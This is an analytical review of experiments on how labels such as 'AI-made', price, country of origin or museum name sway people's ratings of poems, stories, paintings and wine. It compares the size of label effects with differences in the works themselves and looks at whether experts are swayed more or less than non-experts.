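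Raj and colleagues ran a similar test of beliefs about AI's emotional abilities. In several of their mediation analyses, the penalty disappeared after they adjusted for how emotionally capable the author seemed. In another experiment, some participants read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities before reading a story. The article changed their beliefs about AI, but the penalty remained clear among them. This casts doubt on the idea that the penalty comes from seeing AI as less emotionally capable, but doesn't fully refute it, because beliefs about AI in general may differ from impressions of a particular author.

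People may also mark AI art down to defend their sense of what is special about humans, but the evidence is mixed. In two experiments with about 900 people each, Raj and colleagues measured whether readers felt that AI threatened their identity, and found that this feeling did not account for the penalty. Zhang and colleagues, with 120 participants, found a stronger bias when people saw AI as an existential threat. Both results could be right, because feeling that AI endangers humanity is different from feeling that it endangers one's own identity.

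Zhang and colleagues also report that people paid less attention to the emotional side of AI-labelled paintings, and that the bias shrank when people judged by scientific rather than artistic criteria. Raj and colleagues found no such reduction when readers judged stories for coherence and objective quality. Stories may be harder to judge impersonally than a task with scientific criteria, whatever instructions readers are given.

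### Is the penalty fading?

The penalty seems to be shrinking. In the wider meta-analysis, the average effect was −0.47 in studies from 2010 to 2014, −0.42 from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 from 2020 onwards. In the most recent studies, the penalty for beliefs and judgements had disappeared (0.02), but small penalties remained for feelings (−0.17) and behaviour (−0.19).

The studies in this analysis appeared between 2002 and 2023, so few cover the period since ChatGPT made AI writing familiar. Researchers also asked about different products in different years, and "AI" described a much weaker technology in 2012 than in 2022. If the label used to signal poor performance and no longer does, the penalty could shrink even if people value human work as much as before. For art and fiction, the part of the penalty that comes from valuing human work may last longer.

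Raj and colleagues found no sign that the penalty shrank between March 2023 and June 2024, though 15 months is a short time for attitudes to change. They had suggested in a withdrawn draft that it might weaken as people got to know AI, because readers familiar with AI tools seemed to mark down first-person poems less. But across the 16 published experiments, which include the one with those poems, familiarity with AI had no consistent effect on the penalty.

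De Rooij suggests that younger viewers' weaker reaction may reflect a generational shift, and compares resistance to AI with early resistance to photography. If people keep the attitudes they form when young, the average penalty should fall as younger generations replace older ones, but it may not if people become more attached to human art as they age. The pattern may also be specific to visual art, since the wider meta-analysis found no relation between participants' age and the size of the effect.

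In the newest experiments, Todasco and Cesare found no clear penalty for stories that an AI system wrote in May 2025, while Zhang and colleagues, who published in 2026, found a substantial one. The studies differed in country, art form and design, so we can learn almost nothing about change over time by comparing them. The penalty is probably smaller than it was for the AI of the 2010s, but there is no good evidence yet that it has fallen for creative work since 2023. Researchers could test whether it has fairly cheaply, by repeating one of Raj and colleagues' larger experiments with the same texts, labels and recruitment method.

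## Does the label matter as much as the work itself?

Whether a 6% penalty matters depends on how much the works differ. If readers like one story two points more than another on a seven-point scale, a label that takes off 0.3 points won't change which one they prefer. If they like the two about equally, the same label determines which one they prefer. Comparing the two effects requires an experiment that varies both the work and the label, and few researchers have run one.

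### Wine: price, country and acidity

Veale and Quester (2008), in *Consumer Sensory Evaluations of Wine Quality*, gave 263 people Chardonnay at three levels of acidity, with three stated prices and three stated countries of origin. The stated price and country varied independently of the wine, so most of the labels can't have been true.

They used conjoint analysis, a market research method for working out how much each feature of a product contributes to people's overall opinion of it. Three features with three levels each make 27 combinations, too many for one tasting. Researchers can instead serve a balanced selection of as few as nine, in which each price appears equally often with each country and each acidity. They then fit an equation:

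rating = constant + price score + country score + acidity score

Each price, country and acidity level gets its own score. The weight of a feature is the gap between its best and worst scores, as a share of all three gaps:

weight of price = price gap / (price gap + country gap + acidity gap)

Price and country each had more weight than acidity. The three weights add up to 100%, so acidity counted for less than a third.

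But the weights depend on how far apart the researchers set the levels. Suppose the gaps are 1.0 for price, 0.6 for country and 0.4 for acidity, which gives weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the researchers test a wider range of acidity and its gap doubles to 0.8, the weights become 42%, 25% and 33%, so acidity overtakes country even though nobody's taste has changed.

The comparison is therefore fair only if the acidity levels differed enough for drinkers to notice and covered as much of the range found in shops as the prices did. The weights can't show whether it met these conditions. A blind tasting of the same glasses could at least show whether people can taste the difference. We can't safely assume they can, because in Roman Weil's experiments most tasters failed to pick out the odd glass even when the wines differed tenfold in price.

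Acidity is also at a disadvantage because people disagree about how sharp a wine should be, while most take a high price as a good sign. If half the tasters prefer the sharpest wine and half the mildest, their average scores for the two will be equal. A researcher who averages the scores before calculating the weights will then find that acidity hardly matters, even if everyone noticed it. Acidity is also only one part of taste, so the experiment supports the claim that price matters more than these differences in acidity, but not that it matters more than taste as a whole.

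The order can change with the product. *Tasting quality*, by Veale and Quester, used the same design with Brie and varied its fat content. Price again had the most weight, but fat content came second. Perhaps people find it easier to taste fat in cheese than acid in wine, or agree more about how much they want. The cheese experiment had 263 participants, as the wine experiment did, and they were possibly the same people. *Do consumer expectations match experience?* (Veale and Quester, 2009) compares a survey with a Chardonnay tasting that also had 263 participants. That tasting is apparently the same wine experiment, so it doesn't count as a replication.

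### Paintings with the wrong label

Angelina Hawley-Dolan and Ellen Winner tested whether people can judge a painting on its merits despite a false label. In *Seeing the Mind Behind the Art* (2011), they paired works by abstract expressionists with works by children and animals. The paintings in each of the 30 pairs matched in at least two of colour, line quality, brushstroke and medium. According to Yong (2011), in *A child couldn’t paint that*, 32 art students and 40 psychology students took part. They said which painting in each pair they liked more and which was the better work of art. The first pairs had no labels, and the later ones had labels such as "artist" and "monkey", which were sometimes correct and sometimes swapped.

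In The Wall Street Journal's *Could Your Child Really Paint That?* (2018), Winner reports that people without art training chose the artist's painting as the better work 79% of the time with correct labels, 65% with no labels and 62% with swapped labels. Guessing would give 50%, so they chose the artist's painting 15 points more often than chance without labels and 12 points more often with swapped labels. About four fifths of the preference therefore remained when the labels were swapped.

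In these figures, the label mattered about 0.4 times as much as the painting itself. Averaged across the correct and swapped labels, people chose the artist's painting 70.5% of the time and the other painting 29.5%, a content effect of 41 percentage points. They chose the painting labelled "artist" 79% of the time when the label was correct and 38% when it was false, an average of 58.5%. They chose the painting with the other label 41.5% of the time on average, so the label effect was 17 points.

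In an interview published by HuffPost (2011), Hawley-Dolan called the labels' influence minimal. That seems too strong for a 17-point effect, although she is right that false labels did little harm. Compared with no labels, correct labels added 14 points and swapped labels subtracted only 3. People may accept a label that agrees with what they see and doubt one that doesn't. Participants also saw both correct and swapped labels, so some may have realised that the labels were unreliable. People who trust a label could be more willing to follow it over their own judgement.

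The labels affected which work untrained students judged better, but not which they liked more. Similarly, a listener who learns that the Liszt recording was sped up may enjoy it just as much but think less of the pianist.

Hawley-Dolan and Winner's result is compatible with Kirk and colleagues' experiment with the gallery and computer labels, although Yong writes that the two conflict. Both experiments showed that a label can change ratings. Only Hawley-Dolan and Winner also varied the quality of the paintings, and they found that people cared more about quality than about the label.

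Winner's team later looked for visible differences between the artists' works and those by children and animals. They showed people the same images one at a time, without mentioning children or animals, and asked them to rate each on several qualities. The artists' works scored higher only on how intentional they seemed and how much visual structure they had. Eye tracking also showed that people choosing the better of two works looked at the artist's for an average of 9.17 seconds and at the other for 6.66.

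Simkin (2011), in *Abstract art grandmasters score like class D amateurs*, argues that the difference between the artists' paintings and those by children and animals is small. When the paintings were unlabelled, art students judged the artist's work better 67% of the time. In a perception experiment, people judged a 100-gram weight heavier than a 96-gram one 72% of the time, so Simkin puts the artists less than 4% ahead. He also compares the 67% figure with chess, where a player who wins that share of games is less than 200 rating points stronger than the opponent, a gap of at most one class.

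The comparison is misleading because nearly everyone agrees on which way a scale should tip, while people have different tastes in art. If 67% of people prefer coffee to tea, that doesn't mean the two drinks are almost the same. But Simkin's scepticism is a useful reminder that the figures of 65% and 67% apply only to these particular pairs. The researchers chose the works in each pair for their similarity, so the content effect would probably have been larger with less careful matching.

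### Poems by poets and by ChatGPT

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery ran an experiment that allows the same comparison for AI-generated poems, and Chen and colleagues have reanalysed the data. Participants read ten poems. Five were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, and ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the other five in the styles of five other poets. One group was told that a named poet had written each poem, another that an AI program had written them all, and a third group of 230 people was told nothing about who wrote them. The human and AI poems therefore both appeared under each label.

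Readers who saw no author rated the AI poems 5.30 out of 7 for how good they were, and the human poems 4.18. The content effect is 1.12 points in favour of AI. Naming a human poet instead of an AI program raised ratings by 0.81 points. Dividing one by the other gives the relative size of the label effect:

0.81 / 1.12 = 0.72

The same two numbers give a forecast of what would happen if every poem had a truthful label. The AI poems would keep their advantage in content, while the human poems would gain the advantage of the label:

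AI poems' lead with truthful labels = content effect − label effect = 1.12 − 0.81 = 0.31

AI poems would still be ahead, but by only about a quarter as much. Given the sampling error in both effects, the lead could be from about 0.06 to 0.56 points, and the ratio from about 0.5 to 0.9.

The 0.31 is an unchecked prediction. The subtraction is exact when both effects come from the same groups, as with the invented pictures at the start. But the 1.12 comes from readers who saw no labels, so the prediction assumes that the two sets of poems would differ just as much once they had labels. Checking this would require separate averages for the AI poems under the AI label and the human poems under the human label, but Chen and colleagues give the label effect as a single average across all ten poems.

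The assumption could easily be wrong. Someone who believes a difficult poem is by Eliot may reread it and find more in it, while a simple poem has less to find on a second reading. The human poems would then gain more from their label than the AI poems, and the lead would be smaller than 0.31.

Part of the content effect may come from readers guessing who wrote a poem when they see no label. In the unlabelled group, people rated poems they believed were written by humans 0.89 points higher than poems they believed were written by AI. They attributed AI poems to humans 61% of the time and human poems to humans 55% of the time. Even if these beliefs caused the whole 0.89-point difference, the gap of 6 percentage points would explain only about 0.05 points of the AI poems' 1.12-point lead.

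A bigger problem is that the human label named a poet, usually a famous one, so some of the 0.81 points must come from the poet's reputation rather than from human authorship. If the label effect were only 0.3 points, roughly the average Raj and colleagues found with an anonymous human author, the ratio would fall to 0.27 and the AI poems' lead would be about 0.8. The label effect also depends on the question used, and was 0.64 points when averaged over all fourteen qualities that readers rated, such as beauty, rhythm and wit.

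### Why there is no single ratio

In Haverals and Martin's experiment with Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, the label had a larger effect than the text. Without labels, the 556 participants chose GPT-4's version as the better match for the named style 55.3% of the time. Truthful labels eliminated that advantage, lowering the figure to 47.8%, while reversed labels raised it to 61.5%. By the same calculation as for the paintings, the content effect is 9.3 percentage points in favour of GPT-4 and the label effect is 13.7 points in favour of the version labelled human.

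The table includes the 13 AI models that Haverals and Martin also used as judges.

| Works and judges | Content effect | Label effect | Label effect / content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract paintings, untrained viewers | 41 points, for artists | 17 points | 0.4 |
| Poems, human readers | 1.12 on a 7-point scale, for AI | 0.81 | 0.7 |
| Exercises in style, human readers | 9.3 points, for AI | 13.7 points | 1.5 |
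| Exercises in style, AI models | 6.1 points, for Queneau | 34.3 points | 5.6 |

The label effects were fairly similar, at 17 points for the paintings and 13.7 for the literary exercises, but the content effects were 41 and 9.3. The ratio of label effect to content effect is therefore more than three times as high for the exercises, mainly because the two versions of each exercise were closer in quality than the two paintings in each pair. If anything, one would expect the label to have a larger effect on the paintings, because people would be harder on a painting by a monkey than on a passage by GPT-4.

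A ratio therefore depends on which works the researchers compare. With a label effect of 0.81 points, poems that differ by 3 points would give a ratio of 0.27, and poems that differ by 0.2 points would give a ratio of about 4, even though readers would be equally biased in both cases. The ratio also depends on who is judging, since AI judges reacted to the labels far more strongly than people did when they read the same passages.

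When both effects are close to zero, the ratio between them is almost meaningless, because dividing one by the other could produce almost any result. Todasco and Cesare, for example, found no reliable effect of the author's name on any of their measures, and only weak evidence that readers enjoyed one of the two stories more than the other (p = 0.076).

A ratio also can't combine numbers from unrelated experiments. For example, van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues measured a content effect without labels in *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*. They matched 50 lesser-known works by famous painters with pictures in similar styles made by the image generator DALL·E 2. When 127 people chose the picture they liked more from each pair, they chose the AI picture more often (d = 0.48).

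The 0.48 isn't directly comparable with the average AI penalty for creative writing, d = 0.24, so the two figures don't show that the label matters half as much as the work. The 0.48 is how far people's choices were from 50%, divided by how much people varied, while the 0.24 describes a difference between ratings. The 0.48 would also tend to rise if each person judged more pairs, because each person's average would contain less noise.

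The pictures also limit what the experiment can show about art in general. They were 200 pixels wide, too small to show much brushwork, and the researchers removed AI images that were clear outliers. For some purposes, a fairer comparison would include every image the generator produced.

Even within one experiment, an average can hide how much the works matter. Suppose viewers rate the AI picture one point higher in half the pairs and the painting one point higher in the other half. The average difference between AI and human work is zero, which makes the ratio of the label's effect to that difference infinite, even though viewers have strong preferences in every pair. It is better to compare the label's effect with the spread of average ratings across all the works. If the standard deviation between works is 0.6 points and a label lowers a picture's rating by 0.3, a middle-ranked picture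 falls below about 69% of the others. If the standard deviation is only 0.15, the same label puts it below about 98% of them. A small penalty can therefore be decisive when works are rated closely. These percentages assume that the ratings follow a bell curve and that only one picture is labelled.

### When people can't tell AI work from human work

If an AI-made picture and a human painting are equally good, people who see truthful labels will rate the painting higher, and the whole gap will come from the labels. As AI work approaches the quality of human work, labels will therefore determine which work people prefer in more cases, even if their attitude to AI stays the same. A finding that the label matters ten times as much as the work would then be weak evidence of prejudice, because the works may have differed little in quality.

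However, people can strongly prefer one of two works even when they can't tell who made them. The readers who saw no author identified the source of only 47.3% of the poems correctly, slightly worse than guessing, yet they rated the AI poems more than a point higher. If the prediction above is right, the AI poems would still have been rated higher with the label.

Viewers who recognise an AI picture may mark it down even without a label. Van Hees and colleagues asked another 137 people to pick out the AI picture in each pair, and they did so more often than expected by chance. The more often people preferred the AI picture in a pair, the easier it tended to be to detect (r = 0.42). Adjusting for brightness, contrast and visual complexity hardly changed this correlation, so some less obvious feature probably makes these pictures both attractive and recognisable.

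How much a label changes people's choices therefore depends on how much better or worse they find the AI work, and testing whether they can spot AI work doesn't measure that. Labels are most likely to change which work people prefer when the AI work is only slightly better. If AI work becomes clearly better than the human work it competes with, labels will narrow its lead but rarely reverse it. Labels will widen the existing gap if AI work remains worse.

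Producers can also offset the penalty by being selective. Suppose again that the ratings of a generator's pictures have a standard deviation of 0.6 points and the label takes off 0.3. The better of two pictures will be rated about 0.34 points higher on average than a single picture, which is enough to cancel the penalty if the publisher can tell which one people will prefer. A painter can be selective too, but making a second painting takes much longer.

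## Are non-experts swayed less than experts?

Most people who see an AI label will not be experts in painting, fiction or journalism. A label might affect them differently from experts for three reasons, which would not all change the effect in the same direction.

Non-experts may perceive less of the difference between a good work and a weak one, and they may rely more on labels because they have less other information to judge by. Both would make the label effect larger among non-experts. But a label may also mean less to them, as "Barolo" does to someone who has never heard of the wine, and that would make the effect smaller.

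The weighted average from Rangel's argument about wine can combine all three. Subtracting the judged quality of the same work under two labels removes the part that comes from the senses:

label effect = (1 − w) × (E₁ − E₂)

Here E₁ and E₂ are the quality a person expects under each label, and w is the weight they put on what they sense. Suppose a novice has a w of 0.6 and expects 2 points more from a famous label than from an obscure one. The label effect is 0.8 points. An expert with a w of 0.8 relies on labels half as much, but if she expects 5 points more from the famous label, the effect is 1.0 point. If she expected only 3 points more, it would be 0.6. An expert can therefore rely on labels less than a novice does and still change her rating more.

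### Do experts perceive more?

Experts seem to have less of an advantage in perception than their reputation suggests. The trained tasters in Goldstein and colleagues' blind tastings slightly preferred expensive wines, so they may have noticed something that others missed. But Masset and Raub cite recent research suggesting that wine experts don't necessarily have sharper senses than novices, and stand out mainly for their ability to describe what they taste. They also cite Robert Hodgson's analysis of 65 panels of professional wine judges, which found that the wine was the only significant influence on the scores in just 30 panels.

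In Hawley-Dolan and Winner's unlabelled pairs of abstract paintings, art students chose the artist's painting as the better work only 2 percentage points more often than people without art training.

Art education doesn't reliably help people recognise AI work either. In *Judging AI-generated paintings*, Huang, Shen and Gan (2026) showed 356 people six pairs of pictures, each with a historical painting and an AI-made counterpart, and asked which one AI had made. Average accuracy was 54.9%. Of three groups with different amounts of art education, only the group with some art background did significantly better than guessing. In two of the pairs, most participants took the human painting for the AI one. Six pairs are too few to show how well artists recognise AI pictures in general, but the result gives no reason to assume that they would recognise them without a label.

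Non-experts can also react more strongly than experts to the painting itself. *Looking Expensive* (Li, 2024) describes an experiment in which novices' ratings fell as paintings became more abstract, while experts' ratings stayed about the same. In another, novices preferred intact pictures to ones with missing sections, but art historians and restorers, who surely noticed the damage, said they found both about equally attractive.

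### Wine drinkers, students and traders

Some evidence suggests that non-experts rely more on labels. *Intrinsic and extrinsic quality cues* (2005) describes research by Rao and Monroe on how women judge the quality of blazers. Fashion experts relied more on the garments themselves, while less expert buyers relied more on price. According to Masset and Raub, Aqueveque's *Ignorant experts and erudite novices* (2018) found similarly that wine experts used extrinsic cues less than novices did.

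How much a label sways non-experts also depends on the kind of label. Depetris Chauvin, Valentin and colleagues (2024), in *Country-of-Origin as bias inducer in experts' wine judgments*, cite a study by D'Alessandro and Pecotich in which wine novices had difficulty judging quality, relied mainly on the country of origin and made only limited use of brand names. Almost everyone has some idea of French wine, whereas a producer's name may mean nothing to a novice. Someone who tested only brand names might conclude that labels hardly affect non-experts.

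Masset and Raub's own experiments seem to contradict Aqueveque. They ran three tastings at a European hospitality school, each with 24 to 34 students who had already taken wine courses, and compared those who considered themselves good tasters with the rest.

In the first tasting, students rated three wines blind and then learned that The Wine Advocate, a review publication, had given the wines 93, 97 and 93 points. The students then tasted two of the same wines again without realising it, and the wines' average scores rose by 11 and 13 points. The self-described good tasters raised their scores significantly more than the other students for one of these wines but not the other. No group tasted the wines twice without hearing the critics' scores, so part of the increase may come from the order of the tasting.

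In another tasting, which used false information, students tasted the same red wine from a decanter, a bottle of €40 Ghemme and a bottle of €150 Barolo. They ranked the wine about 1.4 places higher among the five wines served when it came from the bottles. The effect was roughly one place larger among the good tasters, but that difference is significant only at the 10% level.

The remaining tasting suggests instead that non-experts are swayed more. Half of the students heard the critics' scores and prices of two Châteauneuf-du-Pape wines swapped. Compared with true information, this shifted the wines' relative positions in the quality ranking by about 1.9 places among ordinary students and 0.6 among the good tasters, who still preferred the wine that had actually received the better reviews. This difference is not statistically significant either. The good tasters' willingness-to-pay ranking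 shifted by about 1.9 places, more than their quality ranking did.

Masset and Raub conclude that more experienced tasters are generally swayed more by what they hear, perhaps because they hold firmer opinions or want to show that they know the right answer. The wish to look knowledgeable would change what people report more than what they taste. But Masset and Raub's data can't support a firm conclusion in either direction, and they relied on the students' own opinion of their skill to measure experience. Aqueveque found that less competent tasters tend to overestimate their knowledge and more competent ones to underestimate it. Some of the "good tasters" may therefore have been confident novices, whose stronger reactions would fit Aqueveque's result.

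A much larger experiment, reported in *Sensing or knowing?* (2008), avoided this problem by measuring what 263 people knew separately from what they thought they knew. They were evidently the Chardonnay drinkers in Veale and Quester's experiment. Price and country outweighed taste regardless of people's actual knowledge, perceived knowledge or self-confidence. This is the best evidence that knowing about wine gives little protection against labels. However, knowledgeable drinkers could have given price somewhat less weight without changing the order of the three influences. The participants were consumers, so the result may not apply to professional tasters.

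At a trade fair in Düsseldorf, Depetris Chauvin and colleagues had 22 wine traders from ten countries rate eight Pinot Noirs blind, then rate them again the next day after learning where each wine came from. Ratings of the Argentinian and Brazilian wines fell by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale relative to the French wines. The traders also described some wines differently, calling one Argentinian wine "balanced" when they tasted it blind and "poor" when they knew its origin.

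Lower ratings for the South American wines account for less than half of that 0.6-point loss. Their averages fell by 0.28 points for Argentina and 0.23 for Brazil, while the French average rose by 0.34. That rise came entirely from one French wine, which went from 3.91 to 4.77, while the other fell slightly. Compared with Swiss wines, the loss is about 0.4 points. The traders always tasted blind first, so a change of mood or palate on the second day could have affected the ratings. The experiment is reasonable evidence that knowing a wine's origin can influence professionals, but it can't show whether origin influences them more or less than other people, because no laypeople took part.

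The most famous experiment on this subject has the same gap. In 2001 Gil Morrot, Frédéric Brochet and Denis Dubourdieu reported that tasters described the smell of a white wine dyed red in terms people normally use for red wine. According to Asterisk's *Is Wine Fake?*, the tasters were undergraduates whose only claim to expertise was that they were studying oenology, the science of wine. The experiment showed that colour can strongly influence the words people choose for a smell. It did not show that experts can't tell red wine from white, that the dye changed how good the tasters thought the wine was, or that non-experts would have been swayed less. Tasters also see colour in the wine itself, so its influence is only loosely comparable with that of a label.

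Masset and Raub cite two other experiments in which both experts and non-experts assessed dyed wine. Parr, White and Heatherbell found in 2003 that experts were better than social drinkers at identifying wines with a misleading colour, although the colour still affected them. When Wang and Spence coloured a white wine to look like rosé, everyone had more trouble assessing it, and experts seemed more influenced than beginners. Wang and Spence suggest that experts treat colour as information. A beginner who doesn't know how rosé should taste has fewer expectations based on its colour.

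For wine, there is no good evidence that labels sway non-experts less than experts. Non-experts may rely on price more, as Aqueveque found. The largest experiment found that labels outweighed taste at every level of knowledge, and the experiments that suggest a stronger effect among experienced tasters are too small to settle the question.

### A sponsor's logo and a museum's name

Expertise seems to protect people's judgement of art from information unrelated to art. *Domain expertise insulates against judgment bias by monetary favors* (2011), by Ulrich Kirk, Ann Harvey and Read Montague, used art experts to repeat the earlier test of whether people prefer paintings shown next to their sponsor's logo. Medical Xpress' *Expertise provides buffer against bias in making judgments* (2011) reports that 20 experts and 20 non-experts took part. The experts had formally studied a visual art subject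 and worked in the field for at least five years. The supposed sponsor paid each participant $300, and the paintings were by London art students.

Most of the non-experts preferred the paintings next to their sponsor's logo, but the logo had no detectable effect on the experts. In brain scans, a region involved in preferences was more active in non-experts when the sponsor's logo appeared. The experts did not show this increase but had more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region associated with self-control. This region was also more active in the few non-experts who resisted the logo. Kirk and colleagues infer that it suppresses the bias, though activity there could have other causes. With only 20 experts, the study could also have missed a small bias.

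A museum's name had the opposite pattern of effects in one study, raising art professionals' ratings of photographs but not laypeople's. In *The conundrum of Modern Art* (2017), Jan Verpooten and Siegfried Dewitte showed people photographs of women with expressionless faces, some with a false copyright line from the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Dolan (2017), in *Scientist explains prestige-biased learning*, reports that the participants were 106 artists and other art professionals and 87 laypeople. Professionals who saw the museum's name seemed to like a photograph more because they admired the supposed artist, whereas laypeople preferred photographs of attractive faces.

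These two experiments are compatible if experts respond to labels that mean something in their field. An artist learns nothing about a painting from a sponsor's logo, but the museum's name means that curators chose the picture, and someone who works in the art world knows how selective they are. Verpooten and Dewitte's professionals also had good reason to want the help of the museum's name, since they were no better than laypeople at telling the ordinary portraits from genuine works in the museum's collection. In the equation, an expert's expectations would differ widely between "museum" and "no museum" but hardly at all between the two logos.

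Li compared three groups in a single experiment, with 124 novices, 45 people with moderate knowledge and 37 experts in the final analysis. Nearly all the experts were career artists. Participants saw images of 16 paintings, each digitally placed in either a museum or a street, and stated the most they would bid for each at an auction if money were no object. Half of the paintings came from art reference books and half from the website of a gallery for emerging artists. No text named the artists.

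Because some bids were enormous, Li analysed their logarithms. Converting the averages back into ratios shows how many times higher the typical bid was:

| Group | Museum compared with street | Established compared with emerging artist |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Moderate knowledge | 1.3 | 10 |
| Experts | 3.7 | 290 |

A typical expert bid rose from about $13,000 in the street to $48,000 in the museum, and a typical novice bid rose from $1,700 to $2,800. The setting therefore seems to have influenced experts more than novices, although the difference between the three groups' reactions narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). People with moderate knowledge reacted least, so Li's results don't show that the setting's influence increases steadily with expertise.

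The right-hand column, however, shows that the museum's effect on experts was only about a quarter as large, on the logarithmic scale, as the effect of whether the painting was an established work. Novices bid the same for both kinds of painting, so the setting mattered more to them than the kind of painting did. Whether the setting swayed experts more therefore depends on whether one compares price changes between the groups or compares the setting's effect with the painting's effect within each group.

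But much of the difference between the paintings probably came from memory. Experts rated their familiarity with the established works at 5.4 out of 7, against 3.7 for novices. An artist who recognises a picture from a reference book knows that it is expensive without judging its merits, just as if it were labelled. Li found no significant correlation between familiarity and price among experts, but with 43 experts the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

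The museum may also have affected people's beliefs about the paintings' market value more than their enjoyment of them. In *How Context and Painting Attributes Affect Aesthetic Judgment Across Expertise* (2025), participants in the same two settings rated the aesthetic quality of paintings instead of pricing them. The setting had no significant effect overall, though novices gave higher ratings to paintings shown in the street.

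Laypeople do respond to prestige when researchers make it obvious. The University of Vienna's *We like what experts like* describes an experiment in which students rated paintings after learning how museum curators, fellow students or unemployed university dropouts had supposedly judged them. The students' ratings followed the opinions of curators and fellow students, and they also preferred paintings with high prices. Viewers have to know the museum to make sense of a bare copyright line, but anyone can understand that an expert liked a picture or that it cost millions.

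One experiment with 40 people suggests that an irrelevant favour affects non-experts more than experts. Stronger evidence, from an experiment with 193 people, suggests that a museum's credit line affects non-experts less, though that experiment used only one museum and one kind of photograph.

### Do artists react more strongly to an AI label?

Artists may react more strongly to an AI label than non-experts do, even if they are better at judging the picture itself, because they earn a living from pictures and the label can tell them about more than how one was made. Scientific American reports that more than 6,000 artists protested when the auction house Christie's sold a collection of AI-made art in early 2025, because developers had trained the models on copyrighted images without permission. In a British survey, more than half of the novelists thought AI could end their careers.

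One direct test supports this. *The Role of Artwork Origin and Art Experience in Aesthetic Evaluation*, a bachelor's thesis with 199 participants, found that people with more art experience showed a larger gap between their ratings of art labelled human-made and art labelled AI-made. Because it is a small student project, it is only a hint that the label affects non-experts less. Age could also explain the result, since older people react more negatively to AI art and have had more time to gain experience.

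Qin, Chai and Zhong (2026), in *Dual-pathway processing of AI-generated Chinese ink painting*, showed 60 professional artists and 60 non-artists AI-generated, traditional and digitally painted ink works without revealing their origin. The two groups agreed on how expressive the pictures were but differed considerably on how culturally authentic they seemed. Before the experiment, the researchers had suggested that revealing AI authorship would lower authenticity ratings most among people who know the tradition well. That is plausible, because ink painting values the physical movement of the brush, but a blind test can't confirm it. Like Chen and colleagues' test with 50 unlabelled pictures, this experiment can only show how people respond to what they see or guess for themselves.

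A person's beliefs about creativity may matter more than their knowledge of art. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) found in four experiments, with 1,708 participants in total, that people liked the same artwork less when it was labelled as AI-made. In one experiment, the bias was stronger among people who believed more firmly that creativity is uniquely human. People who have never studied art can hold this belief, and an artist who works with image generators may reject it. Comparing experts with non-experts could therefore miss the effect of this belief.

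Millet and colleagues did not randomly assign people to believe in human uniqueness, so people who hold this belief may also differ from others in age, religion or experience with technology, any of which could explain their stronger reaction. An experiment that changed the belief and then measured the reaction would be more convincing.

Knowledge of AI is separate from knowledge of art, and the evidence on its effect conflicts. *Where does the bias begin?* cites research suggesting that people unfamiliar with technology can be more prejudiced against AI art, but Scientific American reports that people who know more about AI art tend to find it less ethical. Both could be true, because someone who learns about AI may become less suspicious of how AI pictures look and more critical of how companies trained the models. This might also be why Raj and colleagues found no consistent relation between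 familiarity with AI and the penalty for creative writing.

The large meta-analysis of responses to AI labels doesn't show whether artists react more strongly to an AI label than laypeople do. It reports separate averages for experts and non-experts, but those categories describe the human with whom participants compared the AI, not the participants themselves.

A proper test would need many more experts than any of these experiments had. Suppose researchers show each participant one label and divide experts and non-experts equally between an AI label and a human label. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two groups' penalties, the number of people needed in each of the four cells is roughly:

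n = (5.6 / difference in d)²

If the penalty were 0.24 standard deviations among non-experts, the average for creative writing, and twice as large among experts, the difference would be 0.24 and n would be about 545. A study would then need nearly 1,100 experts and as many non-experts. With 60 experts and 60 non-experts, as in the ink painting experiment, it could reliably detect only a difference of at least about one standard deviation.

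## Does it matter when the label appears and what it says?

People who learn something unappealing about a drink before tasting it tend to like it less, but learning it afterwards makes little difference. If films worked the same way, an AI label in the closing credits would lower ratings less than one at the start.

### Bad news before or after a drink

The vinegar experiments in *Try it, you'll like it* involved nearly 400 customers at two pubs in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Strange Brew*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes three versions. In the first, customers compared Budweiser with Budweiser containing balsamic vinegar. In the other two, they chose which beer they wanted a full glass of. The last version used Samuel Adams, and customers who knew about the vinegar and still chose the vinegar beer had to mix it themselves.

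With Budweiser, customers who never heard about the vinegar and those who heard only after tasting both preferred the beer that contained it. With Samuel Adams, both groups split about evenly. Customers who heard before tasting liked the vinegar beer significantly less in every version. Hearing afterwards lowered preference slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant.

The researchers conclude that the early news changed the taste itself. Their reasoning amounts to a subtraction:

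early effect = change in experience + change in what people say

late effect = change in what people say

early effect − late effect = change in experience

Suppose people rate a beer 6.0 when they aren't told it contains vinegar, 5.0 when they are told before tasting it, and 5.8 when they are told afterwards. Telling them before lowers the rating by 1.0, and telling them afterwards lowers it by 0.2. The difference of 0.8 is the part of the drop that comes from a change in how they experience the beer.

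This assumes that the news changes what people say by the same amount whenever they hear it. But someone who has just decided that a beer is good may stick to that opinion after hearing about the vinegar, even if the news would otherwise have put them off. If this wish to be consistent hid four fifths of the change, the full change would be −1.0, and the beer would have tasted the same to everyone.

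Consistency is unlikely to explain the whole pub result. The customers who learned about the vinegar after tasting had not yet told anyone which beer they preferred, so they could change their minds without embarrassment. In two of the versions they were also choosing their next drink, which gave them a good reason to switch if the vinegar now disgusted them. Still, people can be reluctant to revise even a private first impression, and this may account for part of the gap. A better test would be to give these customers another sip after telling them about the vinegar. If knowing about it spoils the taste, they should enjoy the second sip less than the first.

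Siegrist and Cousin (2009), in *Expectations influence sensory experience in a wine tasting*, found the same pattern with a critic's score. According to Scientific American's *Grape Expectations*, 136 people tasted an Argentinian red wine that the critic Robert Parker had given 92 points out of 100. Two groups heard the true score and two heard a false score of 72, with one group in each pair hearing it before tasting and the other between tasting and rating. A fifth group heard no score. The low score led to lower ratings than the high score when people heard it before tasting, but the ratings did not differ significantly when they heard it afterwards.

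With about 27 people in each group, however, the experiment could easily have missed a late effect. It could reliably show that the early effect was larger than the late one only if they differed by at least about 1.1 standard deviations, by the same formula as for experts and non-experts. Comparing 72 with 92 points also doesn't show whether the low score lowered ratings or the high score raised them.

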